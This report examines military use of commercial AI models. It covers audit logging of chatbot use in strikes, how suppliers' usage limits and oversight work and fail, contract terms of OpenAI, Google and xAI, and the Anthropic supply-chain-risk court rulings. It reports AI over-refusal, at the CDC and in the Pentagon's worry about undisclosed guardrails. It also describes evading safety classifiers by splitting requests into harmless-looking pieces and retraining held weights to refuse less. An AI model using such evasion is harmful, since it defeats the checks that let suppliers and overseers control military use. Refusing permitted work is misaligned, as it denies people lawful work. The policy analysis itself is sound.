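An investigator could tell whether a chatbot summarised information or recommended action only from logs that record each request, the documents the model received, its answer and the user. In the Caracas case, a few such entries might have shown whether Claude condensed reports or helped to plan the assault. Chat logs alone would not show what staff did with the answer, so target files and intelligence reports also need to mark the passages a model wrote. In the ship case, those marks were missing, or nobody noticed them until the aircraft were airborne.

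The public cannot read logs from a secret network, and publishing them would expose sources and targets. An inquiry can read them and publish its conclusions. Amnesty International USA has called on the Pentagon to release its findings on Minab and to cover the use of AI as well as the intelligence, the targeting decisions and the precautions. Useful findings would answer some narrow questions:

- Was the school on the target list before Maven processed it?
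- Did Maven rank it, and from which data?
- Did a language model summarise any part of its file?
- Did the officer who approved the strike see the analyst's note, or only a summary?

Even grave civilian harm doesn't oblige the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened, according to the commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks an answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. Without such checks, he argued, a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

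A register of military chatbot uses would help before anything goes wrong. The Pentagon's list of AI activities is classified, and even if it were public, outsiders would learn little from an entry reading "language model in Maven". A useful entry would name the task, such as summarising intercepts for target files or ranking sites by importance, along with the model, the date the use began and the staff who receive the output. The entry would need updating whenever the task changed, since a model can move from summarising to ranking without any new software.

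Even members of Congress lack this basic information. Iran's Mehr News Agency, in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, quoted one senator as saying there was no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting in the war at all, "but I need to know that for a fact". CENTCOM's commander had credited AI tools with speeding up the strikes.

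## Can a supplier forbid some military uses?

Anthropic's terms barred some uses of Claude, but the company seems to have had to ask Palantir how the military used it in Caracas. A supplier can't enforce a limit if it can't tell when a customer breaks it, unless the product itself prevents the forbidden use. Suppliers have tried to set limits through contracts, usage policies, training, filters, control of the servers and their own staff on site.

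### How suppliers set limits, and how the limits fail

A contractual limit on military use is a promise by the buyer, and if the buyer breaks it, the supplier can object, go to court or end the agreement. According to Lawfare, an other transaction agreement has only the protections and dispute procedures that the two sides negotiated. The Pentagon's four agreements of 2025 take this form, so a court's power to enforce a limit may depend on passages that the public can't read.

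A usage policy is the supplier's list of banned uses and normally applies to every customer. The supplier can rewrite it at will, as OpenAI did in 2024. The policy may not apply when another company resells the model. According to OpenAI employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models in 2023, while OpenAI still barred military use, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which had different terms.

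Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The big advantage of trained refusals is that they stay with the model even on a network the developer can't see. But a request often doesn't show what the answer will be used for, and a model that refuses too readily fails legitimate users, such as a medic asking how a nerve agent works. Armed forces therefore have good reasons to want fewer refusals, as well as the bad reason of wanting to get around the supplier's limits. A customer who holds a copy of the model can retrain it to refuse less.

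Filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that score each request and answer and block or flag the suspicious ones. The supplier can update them without retraining the model. They can also detect patterns across many conversations, such as one account looking up thousands of Americans. A user can sometimes avoid them by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they do little to restrain a buyer who can have them changed.

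A supplier that runs the servers has more power than any contract clause could give it, because it can log requests, update the model or switch it off. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers at the scene, such as one aboard a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. A drone would need one to keep choosing targets after the enemy jammed its radio, but a model in a data centre could choose the targets before launch, or direct the drone while the link works.

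Some suppliers give up this control. Reflection, one of the companies in the May agreements, is a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW. Anyone who has an open model's files can run it without the maker's involvement, so the maker can do little to restrict its use beyond setting licence terms.

The supplier can also send its own staff. OpenAI has promised engineers with security clearances, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Staff on site can find out what an answer will be used for, which no filter can detect. But they are few compared with the many users, and the government grants their clearances and decides what they may see. OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means. Its researchers might read logs, approve new uses or only give advice when asked.

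### What a supplier loses on a classified network

Suppose a supplier forbids customers from using its model to pick targets unless a person checks each one. On its public service, a filter could flag a suspicious conversation, an employee could read it, and the company could close the account. On a classified network, the filter may still flag the conversation, but the alert stays on that network. Only someone with the right clearance can read the conversation, and that person would commit a crime by describing classified details to colleagues without clearance.

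The supplier also learns less about the model's mistakes and the tasks people rely on it for. It may have to wait for the customer's permission to install a fix. Most importantly, it loses the evidence it would need to show that the customer had broken the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to find out about the violation. In a February article on how to make sure the Pentagon keeps to agreed terms, Axios quoted the view that oversight "on the back end" was part of "the whole game".

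In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, OpenAI said the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers. Its National Security Principles, published in July, are more cautious. In them, OpenAI accepted that it might work in highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited", but said it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor" can oversee their use. It also said that government officials should oversee use in high-risk cases, with audit logs and other tools where needed. The two statements are compatible if cleared OpenAI staff run the classifiers inside the network. If they don't, OpenAI depends on the government to check its own compliance with the company's limits.

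### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon's leaders did not want suppliers to set any such limits. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth gave two orders to put this into effect. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary buying criterion. Hegseth linked objectivity to a ban on models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, but did not say how anyone would measure it. A test of whether a model gets disputed facts right would be useful to any buyer, but one that counted refusals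 as ideology would penalise suppliers for their safety training.

The memorandum also shows which lawful uses Hegseth had in mind. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is GenAI.mil, which he wanted to offer at all classification levels. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which a model does what people intend.

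In February the new contract language was not yet public, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause since, and it is unclear whether the CDAO met its deadline on objectivity. But the Pentagon got much of what it wanted by negotiating with one company at a time. By the end of April, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted some version of "lawful use" for classified work, and the May agreements had similar wording.

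The government's civilian buyers, by contrast, moved away from a broad licence. An early draft of a GSA contract clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). GSA dropped that licence from the version it released for comment in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). So federal buyers do not always insist on a broad licence, even under the same president.

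### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI lists three exclusions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It has published the contract wording it considers relevant. Google has not published its wording, so its terms come from The Information, which saw or heard of the contract. Other outlets quoted that report. For xAI there is only Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which reports that the company accepted the Pentagon's standard and that a defence official confirmed it had signed.

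| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | "any lawful government purpose" | "all lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | Not to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | "should not be used" for them, or for target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit made public |
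| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with bought data | "should not be used" for mass surveillance | No limit made public |
| High-stakes decisions | Not to take over decisions that already need human approval | No limit reported | No limit made public |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not known |

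OpenAI's public summary of its weapons limit rules out any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the clause itself does so only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop, so if officials approved a weapon that chooses its own targets, the clause probably wouldn't forbid using OpenAI's models to direct it. OpenAI's broader assurance therefore depends mostly on its control of the hosting and the filters.

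The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way, since it covers only decisions that need a person's approval under existing rules. It still has some value, because an official who let a model make such a decision would break a government rule and also put the Pentagon in breach of contract, which would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract.

OpenAI's limit on surveillance goes further than the law. Its first published wording covered only "private information", which would have left out location, web-browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After protests from users and its own employees, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. Buying such data is generally legal, so the ban excludes something that "all lawful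 purposes" would otherwise allow. Both terms can stand in the same contract because courts usually let a specific term prevail over a general one.

The new wording still has gaps because it covers only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance. An analyst could ask the model to study the movements of every phone near a foreign embassy, and many of those phones would belong to Americans whom nobody had set out to track. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, written within days of the deal, called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

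Google's terms are looser. Google and the Pentagon agreed that the company's AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition, and "should not" reads more like advice. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the terms would allow supervised mass surveillance. Google's text is stronger than OpenAI's on one point, because it names target selection.

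Another clause denies Google any right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). More than 600 Google employees signed a letter about the company's classified work. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that offering its commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible approach, and that the company still opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

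### Targeting under OpenAI's July principles

OpenAI's National Security Principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and to new deals. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. The company does not exclude offensive operations, arguing that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose.

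Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" either. Systems that automate large parts of it get closer scrutiny, and reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. OpenAI adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must set the conditions in advance, including the type of target, the area and the length of time.

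Under that approach, an officer could authorise a group of drones to attack any air-defence radar inside a certain area for the next six hours, without anyone approving each attack. The Pentagon would class those drones as autonomous weapons. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its three contractual restrictions are consistent with the principles. They can be, if the contract is stricter than the principles require, but the principles would then allow OpenAI to sign a looser contract next time. The flat ban on directing autonomous weapons comes from the contract as OpenAI describes it, although Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed it to the July principles.

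OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to build up into precedents, as in a common-law system. But it promises only to share these precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, whereas courts publish their judgments.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Congress regulates the use of armed force in general, but autonomous weapons fall mainly under Directive 3000.09, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* pointed out. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so Hegseth can replace it without a vote in Congress, and the president has already ordered an update. The board that the January memorandum created can also waive "non-statutory requirements". That wording could cover parts of the directive, though Hegseth did not say so.

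OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. If a new directive required less control, OpenAI could argue for the old standard and the Pentagon for the new one. An unpublished clause may settle the point, but The Intercept (2026) objected in March that the company and the government would not release the contract.

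Even where there is a statute, it may not give a clear answer. In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that a customer who has promised to use a product only for lawful purposes does not break that promise if the use is only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, so many practices fall into that category. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a practice is legal, and sometimes the only ones.

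Government purchases of personal data show how much a lawful purpose can include. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Government agencies have still bought similar location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, on the view that a purchase on the open market is not a search. Brokers also sell browsing and financial records.

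The work of comparing these records used to limit what anyone could learn from them, as it did with a brigade's supply files. Someone had to work out that the phone kept at one address overnight was also at a clinic on Tuesdays and at a protest in May, then do the same for the next phone. A language model can do this for a whole city, but the law treats each purchase of records much as it did before. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) noted that experts have long warned of this use of AI.

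Accounts of the Pentagon's position on mass domestic surveillance conflict. OpenAI says the department regards it as illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the department's demand for "any lawful purpose" that the government considers it sometimes legal. Both could be right if officials don't count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance.

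### Who should decide?

Hegseth put the government's case bluntly in a speech on 12 January: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The more careful argument is that voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse money and courts can stop illegal acts, but the public has no such power over a company's directors. OpenAI largely agrees. Its principles leave decisions about force and privacy to governments accountable to their publics, not to "a small group of private actors".

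There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers forbid uses. An officer with three chatbots might have to remember three sets of banned uses, and each company could change its own. If an engineer tightened a filter one day, it could block an urgent request about incoming missiles the next. Commanders can't make plans that depend on a tool that might stop working because its maker disapproves of the operation.

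Suppliers can reply that they know their products' faults. The maker of a jet engine sets limits on temperature and running time, and no air force regards this as interference in its command. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that the technology was not ready for many uses, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. He also said the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards it needed. The Pentagon told GAO that it was short of technical experts, so it has reason to take such warnings seriously.

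A company may also decline to sell. Google withdrew from a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google doesn't need to see inside a secret network to enforce this limit, because it doesn't build the product. But the limit works only for custom projects, since Google's general-purpose model is available for any lawful purpose, which could include helping another company's engineers write software for a drone swarm under human supervision.

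The argument from product faults supports limits on autonomous weapons much better than limits on surveillance. With weapons, the worry is that a model will mistake a school for a barracks. The Pentagon could address that worry by running its own tests, and the argument will weaken if models become more reliable. The argument hardly applies to surveillance, where the problem is that a model may be very good at tracking people. The supplier's objection there is moral or political, and the government has its strongest claim to decide such questions. But Congress has not clearly decided whether agencies may use AI to analyse purchased data on Americans. A supplier that refuses to allow this is therefore not overruling a vote, although it is making a decision that the public never asked it to make.

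Suppliers' interests can also lead them to permit too much. The Brennan Center warned that industry leaders are taking a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in. A company that fears losing a contract has a reason to judge a new use acceptable.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, backed the revised contract in March but said the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". He wanted democratic bodies to close the gaps before intelligence agencies got access. OpenAI has said that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, though Broadband Breakfast was still asking on 26 November which uses it meant. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that may simply approve the machine's choice.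 Five seconds is very little time to judge a target, but a law of this kind would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and would narrow every "any lawful use" clause without contracts having to be renegotiated.

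## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what did the courts decide?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control. In March 2026 the Pentagon used two laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which allows officials to exclude it. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other.

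### The talks over two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and signed the prototype agreement with the company in July 2025. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed a range of uses, including offensive cyber operations, but they had always barred the two uses that later caused the dispute. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found no sign that the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

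In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged draft wording by email from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

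Anthropic's two restrictions were narrow. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed. In June, Amodei said that if Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, that would not have violated either restriction. A model could therefore rank targets for an officer without breaking Anthropic's terms.

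The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say. Michael told the court that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with minutes to stop a swarm of drones could hardly wait for the company's approval. Lin described the same conversation as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions fit, since an exception that needs a phone call is more flexible than a flat ban but still leaves the decision with the company.

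At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

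### The orders of 27 February

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his order would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

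Civilian agencies complied within days. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its platform for federal staff, and the housing finance regulator stopped using it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in force.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its lines. He complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the raid on Caracas.

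Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, writing "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to a BBC report, the Pentagon said in September that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven Smart System.

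### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 9 March it sued in the federal trial court in San Francisco over the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
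|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law against attacks on military systems through technology suppliers | Part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
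| What officials must do | Find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress why | Make similar findings and normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

The two definitions share most of their wording, so the outcome depended on a few words. "Subvert" means to undermine, and an adversary is by definition hostile. "Manipulate" can mean something underhand, as in manipulating a witness, but it can also mean handling or controlling something, as in manipulating a lever.

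### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the final ruling. It blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers. The administration then removed the risk labels and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

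In her August ruling, Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the Pentagon's main technical claim was wrong. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the military's requests to Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once someone else has installed it on a military system. The Pentagon and its contractors must test and approve a new version before it reaches those systems. The government's lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes that testing would miss. Lin answered that the same was true of other suppliers' models, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new one.

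The government also pointed to Claude's record of refusing requests, citing some refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. CDC staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or even negligent. The military version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it can't block them and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin described the two disputed restrictions as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

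For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, though the government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without them. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Michael listed the company's public criticism in his memorandum among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. The government threatened a designation only after the argument had reached the press, and it punished the company a day after Amodei's statement. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

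The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the designation came only when the company refused the contract term. This is a good point, because Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February told the company how to avoid the designation. Lin noted that the government also feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and she took this as an admission that signing would not have helped. That inference seems weak, since Hegseth is unlikely to have designated a company that had just accepted his terms.

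The breadth of the orders is better evidence for Lin's conclusion. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon might stop using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop as well, or why a contractor couldn't use it for unrelated business. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

Lin also held that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She cited an August decision by the D.C. Circuit, which required this before the Pentagon could label Hesai a "Chinese military company". If the Pentagon had asked, Anthropic could have explained that it cannot access a model once it is deployed. The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

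### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The same judges heard the full case on 19 May.

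The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by a 2–1 vote on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority decided that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only similarly hostile acts. The majority rejected this, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation. Two of the verbs before "manipulate" suggest hostility, which supports Anthropic's reading. But "extract data" doesn't have to be hostile, and Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which both support the majority's.

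Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes his view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". RedState reports that he called it a "certainty", not just a risk, that Anthropic would manipulate Claude, given the company's restrictions.

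The majority also found that the Pentagon had reason to worry. An Anthropic executive's question about an overseas operation had caused "alarm" at the Pentagon and at the contractor that supplied Claude, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. Lin had viewed the incident differently, noting that the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the morality of the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

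According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless because those steps would not have changed the decision. Lin had thought notice would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. The majority considered this access irrelevant, since Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that training alone could constrain military operations. Anthropic could not have answered that point by explaining how its technology works.

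On the speech issue, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog at Reason, describes the holding the same way in its headline.

Henderson had criticised the designation sharply at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In their case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Krumins and Ligon (2026) write that she dissented because Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That was the majority's view, so their sentence is probably missing a "not". If so, she disagreed with the majority first on whether Anthropic met the definition, before any question about motive or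 procedure.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252. That section covers risks from "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", so the Pentagon could lose under the first and win under the second.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin also ruled on the president's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which were much broader than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and Mondaq notes that the two cases share facts and a record. The courts therefore disagreed about why he acted. Neither court has authority over the other, so both findings stand for now.

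In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may still use Claude, and Lin's injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider orders. Contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Mondaq also reports that the D.C. Circuit stayed its judgment for seven days so that Anthropic could ask for a rehearing. This did little for the company. The judgment only rejected its challenges, so pausing it did not suspend the exclusion, which the court had left in force in April. Anthropic filed its request on 13 October, 18 days after the ruling, by which time a seven-day stay would have ended. (The court usually withholds the formal order that closes a case until seven days after it has dealt with any request for rehearing, so the report may have shortened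 this rule.)

Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

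The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, since full courts agree to rehear very few cases. If the court refuses, Anthropic would have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

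The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction also depended on this decision. Both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Testing each side's best argument

The Pentagon's best argument is that engineers can't tell from a model's weights everything it will refuse. Tests help, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to test. A supplier that trains its moral judgments into a model might add a refusal that nobody discovers until an operation is under way. Lawfare described this as the government's concern about "undisclosed guardrails". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when such a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

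That is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers freely, but it is a weaker reason for a designation. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI lets the company keep "full discretion" over its safety settings. Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it, and they cited its public criticism of them as part of their evidence.

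The government also argued that declining to buy from Anthropic would not address its role as a subcontractor. This is a real problem, because other companies can build Claude into their products. But Lin found that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it.

Anthropic's best argument is that, unlike a saboteur, it acted openly. It stated its limits, put them in the contract, left the model under the Pentagon's control and offered to help replace it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. But even if Congress had foreign infiltrators in mind, it wrote "any person", and courts usually follow the text where it is clear, though the word "manipulate"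 may not be.

Anthropic's openness also doesn't remove the worry about dependability. The company said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", and a commander could reasonably ask what else it might rule out on those grounds in the next model. But Anthropic had kept the same two limits throughout two years of military use, which is some evidence that it was unlikely to add new ones without warning.

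### What the ruling means for built-in limits

Suppose a company sells the Army small drones programmed not to fly near airports. Because the company deliberately chose how its product works, this probably counts as manipulating it under the majority's reading. To exclude the company, the secretary would also have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would do. But the D.C. Circuit accepted fairly thin findings on those points, and § 4713 does not require any sign of hostility. Anthropic argues in its petition that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

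AI developers are especially exposed because they train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, Google and other military suppliers could face the same finding if they fell out with a defence secretary. The ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to exclude anyone, so these suppliers' position depends on keeping officials' trust. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief to the court.

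A supplier's openness may now count against it. Anthropic's public statement of its limits helped it under § 3252, because Lin thought the law was about covert acts. But under § 4713, the majority used the company's own account of how it trains Claude as evidence against it. A developer that wanted to avoid a designation might therefore publish less about what its models refuse to do, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to find the undisclosed guardrails it worries about.

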